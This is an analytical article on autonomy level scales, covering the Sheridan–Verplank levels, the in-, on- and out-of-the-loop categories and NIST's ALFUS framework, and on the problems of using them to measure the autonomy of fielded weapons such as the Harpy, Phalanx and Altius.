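# Autonomy level scales as measures of fielded weapon systems

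## What a scale must do to measure a weapon's autonomy

An autonomy level scale ranks machines by how much they do and decide without a person. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two American engineers, published an early one with ten levels in 1978. Standards bodies, armed forces and campaign groups have since added many more. Commentators now apply these scales to weapons in service, such as guns that shoot down missiles and drones that hunt radars. But most of the people who created the scales wanted to help designers divide tasks between a person and a computer, or to help officials decide which weapons need special approval. Few set out to track what armed forces own and use from year to year.

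Several groups would like such a record. Military planners want to know how far their rivals have gone in making weapons autonomous. Arms-control negotiators need shared categories. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, argues that governments using the same words differently will struggle to write common rules, or even to agree on what is happening. Analysts who worry about losing control of AI want to know how much armed force could act without the cooperation of human soldiers.

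### One attack, function by function

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area, finds or receives a target there, and destroys itself in the attack. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses it to show how a machine can carry an attack through alone. Before launch, the operators choose an area and supply a library of hostile radar signals. The attack then runs through five functions:

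- Navigation: the Harpy flies to the area and patrols it.
- Detection: its receiver registers a radar signal against the background noise.
- Identification: software compares the signal with the library and finds a match.
- Target selection: the match counts as approval, and the weapon commits to attacking that particular radar.
- Engagement: the weapon strikes the radar.

Other lists divide the sequence into more steps. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts tracking between identification and selection. The military routine for fleeting targets is to find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

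The Harpy identifies and selects a target almost simultaneously, which makes the two steps easy to confuse. When several radars match the library and the weapon can attack only one, identification establishes that each radar belongs to the permitted category, and selection determines which one the weapon will hit. Many official texts don't clearly separate the two. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines "target selection" as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon, went further in 2015 and included searching, detecting, identifying and tracking under "select".

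Diplomats have not settled the matter either. A United Nations group of government experts has been drafting a description of lethal autonomous weapons, and Sari traces the wording through its drafts. In August 2024 the weapon had to "identify, select and engage" a target. By November the text read "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify", reasoning that selecting includes it, but the word was back in the text in December. The June 2026 draft still has all three verbs. The conjunctions matter as much as the verbs, because a description that requires a machine to perform every function on its own covers fewer weapons than one that requires only one or two.

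"Identify" is also ambiguous. Sari counts at least five senses of it in the negotiations: detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the one target chosen beforehand, matching it to a stored profile, drawing up that profile before launch, and judging that it is legally a military objective. Profile-matching is now the dominant sense. But a person draws up the profile, so Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated even in a truly autonomous weapon. A coder therefore has to know the point from which to count human involvement. Most definitions count from activation and leave out everything the operators did earlier.

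How a coder rates the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980, can depend on the definition of target selection. The gun searches, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement. Yet the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets from parameters its controller has set, and cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. A coder who accepted that view would record that the Phalanx does not select targets, even though it can open fire by itself.

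### In, on and out of the loop

The most familiar categories describe the person's role in the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined them in the form many later writers use. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input.

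In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) describes the idea of the loop as a simplified expression of how people relate to automated processes. Some of what it leaves out, including the quality of supervision, affects how coders classify weapons. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but had so little real oversight that the weapon was effectively out of it. Two coders could agree that an operator has three seconds to stop a gun from firing and still disagree about the gun's category.

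The phrases also do not always refer to the same decision. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the full SIPRI study (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), applies "in the loop" to any system that needs human input at some stage of a task. That is a looser test than requiring a human command for each use of force. If the task is the whole mission, a drone that needs a person to enter its route but attacks unaided could pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. Each use of the phrases should therefore name the function it refers to. In the ICRC's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, being "on the loop" means being able to intervene and deactivate, and a person can have that power over a single function or a whole system.

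A weapon's position on a scale can also change during a mission. Engineers call it "sliding autonomy" when a machine moves back and forth between needing a person and acting alone, depending on the task, the surroundings and the rules in force.

### Capability, mode and use

A hypothetical frigate has a gun with two settings, manual and automatic. On manual, the radar finds and tracks an incoming missile, and a sailor presses the trigger. On automatic, the gun fires by itself at anything that approaches above a certain speed. The navy's orders allow the automatic setting only on the open sea during a missile alert. While the ship is near a port, the crew shoots down a drone with the gun set to manual.

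The gun is technically capable of selecting and engaging targets alone, but its authorised mode near the port is manual, and it was observed in manual use that evening. A coder working from the manufacturer's brochure would put the gun at the top of a scale, and one working from the ship's log would put it near the bottom, without either making a mistake.

Real weapons raise the same difficulty. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so the drone is autonomous in capability but semi-autonomous in practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) allows for such cases by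 saying that some existing weapons only "have modes" that fit its definition of an autonomous weapon.

The American directive mixes the two standards. The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on purpose, the Altius could meet both definitions as worded.

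Observed use is usually the hardest of the three to establish. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. The panel's description of the drone's capabilities does not establish how it was used in any particular attack.

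### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Another approach classifies machines by their sophistication, without considering the operator. As Boulanin and Verbruggen explain it, an automatic machine responds mechanically to its sensors, follows fixed steps and cannot cope with uncertainty in its surroundings. A factory robot arm is the usual example. Automated and autonomous machines can both handle some variation. Andrew Williams, whose definitions they quote, distinguishes the two by predictability. An automated system follows set rules, so anyone who knows them can predict its output. An autonomous system understands a higher-level intent and chooses among courses of action, so its overall activity is predictable but its individual actions may not be.

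SIPRI found that these distinctions had "proved difficult to measure". Experts disagree about the boundaries, and some regard an autonomous system as just a complicated automated one. Outsiders also have little to observe, because whether a weapon's output is predictable depends on who has seen its code, and "understanding intent" has no agreed outward sign. Boulanin's more basic reason is that autonomy depends mainly on software, and so on how well programmers can break a problem into instructions a computer can handle. It is a diffuse technology that "does not easily lend itself to being tracked or measured".

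A landmine ranks at opposite ends of the two traditions' scales. It ranks lowest by sophistication because its control logic is a single rule, which is to explode if the weight on it falls between two values. Nobody approves or supervises the explosion, so it ranks highest by human role. The ICRC accordingly treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. According to Sari, a typical mine does not select targets, because it reacts to whatever sets it off without choosing between candidates.

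Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing for SIPRI, call autonomy as a general attribute of a system "imprecise, if not meaningless". Instead of grading the whole weapon, they look at which tasks the machine performs alone. This produces a function profile, with separate entries for navigation, identification, selection and other functions. People can still disagree about what selection means, but their disagreement affects only that entry.

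### What a measuring instrument needs

A scale needs a defined unit, the thing that receives the score. A catalogue could list a truck carrying twelve loitering munitions as one weapon system, as twelve munitions or as thirteen machines. For their dataset of 381 military systems, Boulanin and Verbruggen allowed one weapon system to include several platforms, along with the sensors and communication links it needs. They left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because covering them would have required a separate study.

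Networks make it harder to choose what to score. A bomb that steers to fixed coordinates does not select its target. If software at a headquarters chose the coordinates and sent them to the bomb with no person in between, the bomb's score would stay the same, even though the network had selected and attacked a target on its own. Boulanin calls autonomy within a single weapon "self-contained" and autonomy spread across a network "distributed". Just Security expects distributed autonomy to become more common, with individual weapons as parts of a larger network of platforms.

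The attribute needs a definition too. Human role, sophistication and the list of automated functions are different properties, and the landmine's two scores show what happens when a scale does not specify which one it measures. A scale must also be valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. A scale that gave most of its points for flying, landing and avoiding obstacles might be a valid measure of a drone's independence in the air, but it would be a poor measure of how far a machine controls the use of force. The ICRC likewise holds that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target chosen beforehand, does not by itself make something an autonomous weapon.

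Inter-coder agreement is how often independent coders give the same weapon the same score, corrected for chance. The correction matters because most weapons may fall into one category, and coders would then often agree even if they guessed. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders classify the same 100 weapons, and each labels 70 as human-in-the-loop, 20 as human-on-the-loop and 10 as human-out-of-the-loop. They agree on 80 weapons, but with those proportions they would agree on about 54 by chance alone (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

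Coders may disagree even if they are experts. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an American colonel in charge of developing counter-drone technology who believed the Pentagon's directive forbade uses of autonomy that it expressly exempts. This is one anecdote and can't replace a coding trial, but the directive was meant for readers like the colonel. Coders may also differ because the evidence is poor. SIPRI's researchers tried to find three independent sources for each system, often could not verify what they found, and graded the reliability of their entries by colour. A good test of a scale would give both coders the same evidence, so that any disagreement came from the scale.

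Finally, a scale must be sensitive to changes in a weapon's use and software. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and their usual targets are missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC also sees militaries loosening the limits on where such weapons operate and what they attack. If an army switched a supervised weapon from attacking incoming rockets to attacking trucks on a public road, its use would change a great deal, but it would still count as "on the loop". A software update can also give an old drone a new function overnight without changing its name or appearance, so scores need dates and software versions.

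### Nominal and ordinal scales

A nominal scale sorts things into named groups without ranking them, as when a catalogue divides weapons into air, land and sea systems. An ordinal scale ranks its groups but does not specify the distance between them. The categories "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" form an ordinal scale if they measure how little an attack depends on a person. Their definitions do not establish that the step from "in" to "on" is as large as the step from "on" to "out".

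Averages of ordinal scores are unreliable because they depend on the numbers assigned to the ranks. If weapons in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop score 1, 2 and 3, a force with two weapons on the loop averages 2, and so does a force with one weapon in the loop and one out of it. Scores of 1, 2 and 10 keep the same order, but the second force then appears far more autonomous, averaging 5.5 against 2. With scores of 1, 9 and 10, the first force leads by 9 to 5.5. Counting the weapons at each rank avoids this problem because the counts do not depend on the numbers chosen.

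It is not always clear which kind of scale a set of categories forms. Automatic, automated and autonomous are ranks for experts who see autonomous machines as more complex automated ones, but the last two may be only labels for experts who see a difference in kind. Function profiles raise a similar problem, even though each function can have its own ordinal scale. Ranking a drone that navigates alone but waits for a person to choose its target against a fixed gun that chooses targets alone requires someone to decide how much navigation counts relative to target selection.

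## The Sheridan–Verplank levels and their extension to separate functions

The ten-level scale began as a way to describe underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a US Navy contract. The report reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated vehicles, their sensors and their mechanical arms to search the seabed, recover objects and handle things at depth.

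Nobody could yet build a robot that did such work alone. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank suggested two alternatives. One was supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and monitors it. The other was partial automation, and the levels laid out the choices between full manual control and full autonomy.

Most people know the levels from a condensed list that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000:

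| Level | Who produces the options | Who chooses | How the action goes ahead | What the person learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person acts | Not specified |
| 2 | Machine offers a complete set | Person | Person acts | Not specified |
| 3 | Machine narrows the set to a few | Person | Person acts | Not specified |
| 4 | Machine suggests one | Person | Person acts | Not specified |
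| 5 | Machine | Machine, if the person agrees | Machine acts after approval | Not specified |
| 6 | Machine | Machine, unless the person objects | Machine acts after a limited time for a veto | Not specified |
| 7 | Machine | Machine | Machine acts | Machine always informs the person |
| 8 | Machine | Machine | Machine acts | Machine informs the person on request |
| 9 | Machine | Machine | Machine acts | Machine decides whether to inform the person |
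| 10 | Machine | Machine | Machine acts | Machine ignores the person |

On a frigate, a level 2 system would show the crew every radar contact they could fire at. A level 3 system would cut the list to a few, and a level 4 system would recommend one. At all three levels, a sailor decides and fires. At level 5, the system would fire the gun once a sailor agrees, and at level 6 it would fire unless a sailor objects in time. From level 7 up, nobody has a chance to object, and the levels differ only in what the crew finds out later.

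Different steps on the scale therefore change different properties. The lower steps concern options, the middle ones permission, and the last three reporting. Johnson and colleagues complain that this mixes the work with communication between the partners, and it makes "more automated" mean different things at different points.

### How the versions differ

The original was a three-page table with one column for what the person does, another for what the computer does, and arrows showing which step led to which. The condensed list describes only what the computer does. The original title also restricted the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers have applied the levels to whole machines and whole missions.

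A footnote to the original list allowed other combinations. Johnson and colleagues relied on it to build an example that combines the veto of level 6 with the reporting rule of level 8. A gun that gives its crew time to object, and reports what it did only if they ask, would work this way, and it has no obvious row in the condensed list.

In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informed the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but in the condensed list it allows only a restricted time for a veto. A gun that gives a sailor three seconds to veto firing clearly meets the later wording, but a coder using the earlier one could reasonably put it at level 7.

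The definition of level 1 also varies between versions. In the condensed list, the computer offers no help. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, prints a "revised" version in which the person does everything "except for actual operation by machine". If a soldier finds a tank, chooses it as the target and fires a missile that steers itself, the missile is at level 1 under the PetroWiki wording. Under the condensed list, the missile's guidance looks like assistance, so the coder has to look for a higher level.

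*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for air traffic controllers and pilots, lists nine levels instead of ten. It omits the level in which the computer decides whether to inform the person, so the old level 10 becomes level 9. A database that recorded a weapon as "level 9" without naming the version would be ambiguous.

Other organisations have merged levels. An appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces a scheme from the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships. The bureau groups levels 2 to 5 as "smart", levels 6 and 7 as "semi-autonomy" and levels 8 to 10 as "autonomy". It describes semi-autonomy as having a human in the loop. By the Human Rights Watch definitions, a weapon at level 6 would have a human on the loop, and one at level 7 would have the human out of the loop. The grouping may suit ships,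 but for weapons it would put machines that a human can stop in the same category as machines that nobody can stop.

### Four stages instead of one level

In the 2000 paper that contained the condensed list, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed dividing a task into four stages and giving each its own level. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A hospital, for example, could fully automate diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

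Bureau Veritas, another ship certifier, uses a simple version of the idea, which the National Academies also reproduce. For each of its five degrees of automation, it states whether a human or the system performs each stage. At degree A1, the system gathers and analyses information, while a person decides and starts the action. At A2, the system starts the action, but a person keeps the authority to decide. At A3 and A4, the system performs all four stages, and the two degrees differ in whether the system keeps people informed. The definition of A2 requires a person to confirm decisions but also allows a person to reject them, so it doesn't clearly distinguish approval from veto.

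Four of the five weapon functions line up roughly with the stages:

- Detection is acquiring information.
- Identification is analysing it.
- Target selection is deciding.
- Engagement is acting.

The four-stage model has no stage for navigation, which is a whole task with four stages of its own, because a drone has to sense its position, interpret the readings, choose a route and steer. One coder might leave navigation out of an attack profile, another might count it under acquisition because flying brings the sensor to the target area, and a third might count it under action because flying brings the warhead to the target. The cleanest solution is to give the weapon two profiles, one for moving and one for attacking, but the model does not require this.

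The model also fits poorly when a weapon combines two stages, as the Harpy does when a signal match commits it to an attack. One coder can record that the machine performed the decision stage, while another can record that the operators decided when they loaded the signal library, leaving the machine only the analysis. The model does not specify which coding is correct.

Engagement causes a different problem because almost any guided missile steers itself once somebody has fired it. The physical part of the action stage would therefore score high for weapons that nobody calls autonomous. In its table, Bureau Veritas asks who starts the action, which is a more useful question than who carries it out.

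The ten levels are also hard to apply to stages other than decision-making, because they describe decisions. It is unclear what a veto over detection would be, or how a radar could "suggest one alternative" way of receiving a signal. A coder has to invent ranks for these stages, and two coders may invent different ones.

### What the experiments found

If the levels measure something real, moving a system up the scale should have predictable effects on the people who work with it. The best evidence that it does is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage, automated a later stage, or both.

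For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposed, to +1, when they match. It uses only the order of the ranks, so it suits an ordinal scale. The averages were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the automation fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
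| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved people's performance as long as it worked, and worsened it when the automation suddenly stopped. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder. These two results are firmer than the findings on awareness, where five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

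Performance after a failure dropped most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, which in an attack is the line between identification and target selection. Across the six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Only two of the six had measured performance after a failure, so the second correlation is weak evidence.

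The meta-analysis provides limited evidence about measurement. One author ranked the systems and two others checked the ranking, so the study did not test whether independent coders would agree. The ranks also applied only within each experiment, where researchers had built the systems to differ in known ways. None of the experiments compared a system with a high level at an early stage against one with a low level at a late stage. The team wrote that it could not rank such a pair without a scale that fixed the distances between levels, and it doubted that anyone could build one. Real weapons often form such pairs, for instance a landmine and a drone that identifies vehicles well but leaves every attack to a person.

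Another weakness is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Those four showed no consistent pattern in routine performance. Airline pilots did better with more automation, military personnel in a drone-routing task did worse, and air traffic controllers and a second military group showed no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning added an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, in which more automation improved awareness but did not change performance or workload.

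The two sides then argued about nuclear control rooms. In 2020 Wickens and colleagues replied to a longer paper on a control-room experiment. They objected that the failure in it was a stuck valve in the plant, while the software that helped the operators kept running. Software that works could well make a broken valve easier to deal with. They also thought that eight crews per condition might be too few to show an effect. But they accepted that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators, and wrote that its relevance to complex workplaces "remains an open issue". The order of the levels does predict something for students at laboratory tasks, but nobody has shown that it does for gun crews or drone operators.

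### The objection from interdependence

More fundamentally, Johnson and colleagues argue that the levels describe how independent the machine is but leave out how the machine and the person depend on each other. Better experiments would not answer this objection.

They argue in part that "autonomy" has two senses. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without help. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and a Mars rover that engineers direct closely has little of it. A coder could classify a level 6 machine as semi-autonomous from its number alone, as fully autonomous in the first sense if it can do all the work, or as not autonomous at all in the second sense if it starts only when a person tells it to. The same three readings are possible for a naval gun that can handle a missile attack by itself but that the crew switches on only during an alert.

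They also doubt that the levels are in the right order. The scale ranks producing a list of options below choosing from it, but whoever produces the list can leave options out. Suppose a targeting program examines 200 vehicles and shows an officer four of them, and the officer picks one. This is level 3, and the officer formally makes the choice. But if the officer has no other way to learn about the remaining 196 vehicles, the program has already made most of that choice by excluding them.

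The score also depends on the size of the task. Johnson and colleagues mention the driverless cars that competed in a 2007 race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous at the race but would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. Similarly, a missile is fully autonomous if its task is to fly to a set of coordinates, but far from fully autonomous if the task includes deciding what is worth hitting.

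They propose replacing levels with a table that lists what each partner does and what each needs from the other. A person who approves an action needs to know the machine's reasons and how confident it is. The machine needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. Two attack drones that wait for approval would both be at level 5, but their operators could have very different control over the attacks. One drone might show its operator live video, a confidence estimate and nearby buildings, while the other shows only a map reference and a button.

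Research on cars and aircraft suggests that such differences have real effects. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) reviews decades of findings that people are bad at monitoring a machine for long periods. They lose track of what is happening and tend not to look for evidence against the machine's judgement, so that someone nominally in the loop eventually stops supervising the machine in practice.

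A munition that picks its own target and ignores its operator would be at level 10, but people may still have to transport, arm and launch it. This dependence on people matters for any claim about armies without soldiers, but the levels cannot record it because they cover one decision.

### What the defenders claim for the scale

Sheridan has made only modest claims for the levels. Johnson and colleagues quote a later remark that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Canellas and Haga report that in 2018 Sheridan wrote that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", and criticised the American categories for driverless cars as unsuited to their purpose. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* includes Sheridan's comment on the same debate that a science of dividing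 work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". The 2014 article still uses the levels, but as a vocabulary, to show that there are options between keeping an operator in the loop and removing the operator entirely.

The engineer David Kaber has argued that the levels are useful and that designers should keep them until something better exists. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he calls for more detailed levels, based on descriptions of how people respond to each one. Wickens, in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), holds that simpler or more elaborate versions of the model could answer some of the doubts about its use in design. *A conceptual framework of autonomous and automated agents* (2018) argues instead that critics have confused automation with autonomy and so blamed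 design methods for the wrong failures.

Most of this dispute is about design, and a scale that does not help engineers design a weapon might still measure the finished weapon well. But some of the critics' evidence bears on measurement too. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an American aviation report on airlines that had trained pilots with a strict ranking of automation levels. Several airlines dropped the ranking because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations do not fit a single order. Jamieson and Skraaning saw the same problem in industrial plants, where they call assigning levels "a speculative endeavour". The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has also rejected levels for military systems.

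Another reason for caution is that a level in the car standard reflects what the manufacturer intended the feature to do. Canellas and Haga quote a passage from the standard that reads "Levels are assigned, rather than measured". That may be acceptable when a company labels its own product, but an analyst studying another country's weapons needs a level that someone other than the manufacturer can check.

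### Approval, veto and reporting

For a weapon, the most important step on the scale is from level 5 to level 6. Weapons at both levels can have the same sensors and warhead, and an operator at the same screen. But if no response arrives from the operator, a level 5 weapon holds its fire and a level 6 weapon attacks. A response may not arrive because the operator is asleep or overwhelmed, or because an enemy has jammed the radio link.

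This difference also affects how much a force depends on its soldiers. Operators of level 5 weapons can prevent attacks by refusing to approve them, while operators of level 6 weapons have to intervene to stop each one. At level 5, a force can make only as many attacks as its operators have time to approve. At level 6, one operator could nominally supervise a hundred weapons, but could veto few of their attacks if they all came within the same minute. The scale does not specify how long a veto window must last, so a coder should record its length in seconds next to the level.

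Outsiders usually cannot tell from one strike whether the operator had to approve it or could only veto it, since the visible result is the same. They can sometimes find out from manuals, published rules, interviews with operators, or how the weapon behaves after it loses its link to the operator. If a drone finds and attacks a new target while cut off from its operator, nobody approved that target during the flight.

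Levels 7 to 10 are much harder to tell apart, because the differences depend on whether the software sends the operator a message after the attack, and neither wreckage nor video of the strike shows this. A loitering munition destroys itself when it hits, so any message about the result has to come from another sensor. Such reports matter to a commander who wants to halt the next attack, and to investigators afterwards, but they do not change who decided on the attack that has already happened. Two coders without access to the software would mostly be guessing. For weapons in service, merging these levels into one rank for "no veto" would lose little that an outsider could have known.

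## NIST's ALFUS framework: mission, environment and human independence

The Sheridan–Verplank levels give a machine that acts alone the same rank whether it is in an empty field or a crowded city. ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) adds the difficulty of the task and the surroundings. A working group of US federal agencies began it in July 2003 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory.

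Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, use a washing machine to explain why ALFUS considers mission and environment as well as human independence. The machine runs a wash cycle without human help, but few engineers would call it highly autonomous, because its job is simple and its surroundings never change.

### Origins and upkeep

More than 20 military and civilian organisations presented their needs at the first workshop. From 2004 the group worked closely with Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme that then had the Pentagon's largest family of robots that were expected to become more autonomous. Military users wanted a common way to specify how much autonomy they required in a machine, and testers wanted a way to check that the machine met that requirement. Both would normally have access to the machine and its design documents.

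After 17 workshops, the group published its metrics and scoring procedure in December 2007 as a first version with many scales unfinished. A companion volume of definitions, Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), followed ten months later. By then the group had become a committee of SAE International, the engineering body that also publishes the levels for driverless cars. Huang's slides, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, date the change to January 2008.

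SAE International turned the definitions into a standard in 2013. The current edition, *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025), has the status "Stabilized", which means SAE has frozen it at its last active revision. It covers only terms and is still based on the NIST volumes of 2007 and 2008. Neither NIST nor SAE appears to be developing the scoring method.

### The three axes

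Each axis has its own set of metrics:

| Axis | What it describes | Example metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | How hard the job is | Number of subtasks and decisions; how many machines must cooperate; share of the mission the machine can perform without a plan made beforehand |
| Environmental complexity | How hard the surroundings are | Ratio of possible moves to correct ones; density of obstacles; weather; jamming; decoys |
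| Human independence | How little the machine needs a person | Share of mission time that operators spend interacting with it; share of the plan that people made in advance; operator workload |

The main idea for the environment is the "solution ratio", the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would meet its objective. In the middle of a flat field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only 3 of 12 possible moves are acceptable, the ratio is 4, and if none are, it is infinite. The group saw that the ratio misses some difficulties. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, but the tunnel is much harder to get through. So the group added a separate difficulty rating, based on such things as how much wider a bridge is than the vehicle crossing it.

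The same ratio could describe target selection. A hypothetical weapon that is allowed to attack four of the five vehicles in a stretch of desert has a ratio of 1.25. In a town where it is allowed to attack four of 200, the ratio is 50. But the environmental measures the group drafted in most detail concern movement, such as soil type, slope and the frequency of obstacles. Anyone scoring an attack would have to devise their own measures for target selection.

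Other scales were also incomplete. The group rated operator workload as low, medium or high without defining the boundaries between them. It considered measuring workload by the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks or the time an operator could spend looking away. It listed the Sheridan–Verplank levels as a possible metric for human independence but postponed deciding whether to use them.

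The summary descriptions of human independence have a more serious problem for weapons, because they combine the operator's authority with the time spent interacting with the machine. In the middle band, a person approves decisions and interacts with the machine for 36 to 65 per cent of the mission. In the band above, the machine informs people of what it does, and they interact with it for 6 to 35 per cent. Suppose a drone patrols for ten hours and its operator then spends 30 seconds approving a strike. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the mission, which suggests a score near the top of the axis, but the operator's approval puts the drone in the middle band. The ALFUS documents do not specify which criterion takes precedence.

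The bands also don't distinguish a veto from approval, whereas the Sheridan–Verplank scale puts a veto one level above approval. Someone in the group proposed splitting semi-autonomous operation into "by permission" and "by exception", which would probably have captured the difference, but Huang lists it among the unresolved issues.

### Contextual autonomous capability and level of autonomy

ALFUS has two easily confused terms. "Contextual autonomous capability" covers all three axes: the missions a system can perform, the environments it can perform them in, and how independently of people it can do so. "Level of autonomy" refers only to human independence, with the other two axes as context. Huang and colleagues give the example of an ant and a robot that both operate without human help, which could have the same level of autonomy even though their missions and surroundings are very different.

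At the group's first workshop, "level of autonomy" covered all three axes, and the group later renamed the combined idea. Huang's slides, which date from 2008 or later, still show a single "Autonomy Level" scale from 0 to 10. As the level rises, missions and environments get harder and human interaction decreases. An entry such as "ALFUS level 7" in a database could therefore be a rank for human independence alone or a combination of all three axes.

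Contractors on Future Combat Systems used the narrower meaning and defined five levels, from remote control to autonomous, according to how much of the sensing, planning and acting the machine did. Their scale was simpler, but it left out mission and environment, which distinguish ALFUS from older scales.

### Scoring a mission

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the metrics that apply to the mission and give each a weight.
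2. Break the mission into tasks and subtasks until the smallest ones are simple enough to score.
3. Score each of the smallest tasks on the metrics for all three axes.
4. Combine the results into scores for larger tasks, and then for the mission, usually by weighted averages.

The group had no guidelines for choosing weights, so it temporarily allowed only 0 and 1. A metric gets a weight of 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it is not, and every task gets 1.

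Huang and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a reconnaissance mission. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance, scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2, for a result of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. The weight of 1.2 breaks the rule that weights must be 0 or 1. The calculation also divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. With the published arithmetic, a task that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 on a scale that stops at 10. This is only an illustration, but two coders would get different results from the same evidence if one copied it and the other used the standard formula.

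As an alternative to averaging, the 2007 volume recommends taking the lower of two scores in some cases, such as when a machine perceives too poorly to carry out the complex behaviour it is otherwise capable of. Huang's slides compare two general methods. Adding all the scores and rescaling them is simple, but a machine with very slow responses could still get a 7 if its other scores were high. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but it would make the requirements strict and the machines expensive. The slides tentatively suggest a mixture of the two.

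How a coder divides the mission can matter just as much. Suppose an attack consists of five movement tasks that each score 9 for human independence and one target selection task that scores 2. If the coder lists all six separately, the average is 7.8. If the coder first groups the movement tasks under one heading, the average is taken over 9 and 2, and falls to 5.5. Huang and colleagues recommend a decomposition method that NIST developed for robot control, but accept that machines with different capabilities may divide the same task differently.

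For weapons, the scores from step 3 are more useful than the final average. They form a function profile, which shows that the hypothetical weapon moves by itself but relies mostly on a person to choose its target.

### One number or three

ALFUS allows a weighted average of the three axes but does not prescribe a single overall score. The group that developed the framework described the average as "probably an over-simplified index", and greyed out the single number in a diagram of the framework's layers for the same reason.

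An appendix to ALFUS explores one way of producing a single autonomy level. Each axis gets a score from 0 to 3, and the sum gives a level from 0 to 9, with level 10 reserved for the ultimate goal of full autonomy. The appendix calls this a hypothesis, and it works only if every step on every axis is worth the same. Some readers have treated it as the rule. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) presents the sum as "the overall ALFUS level". By that method, a machine under constant remote control with the highest scores for mission and environment (3 + 3 + 0) reaches level 6, the same as a machine that scores 2 on every axis (2 + 2 + 2).

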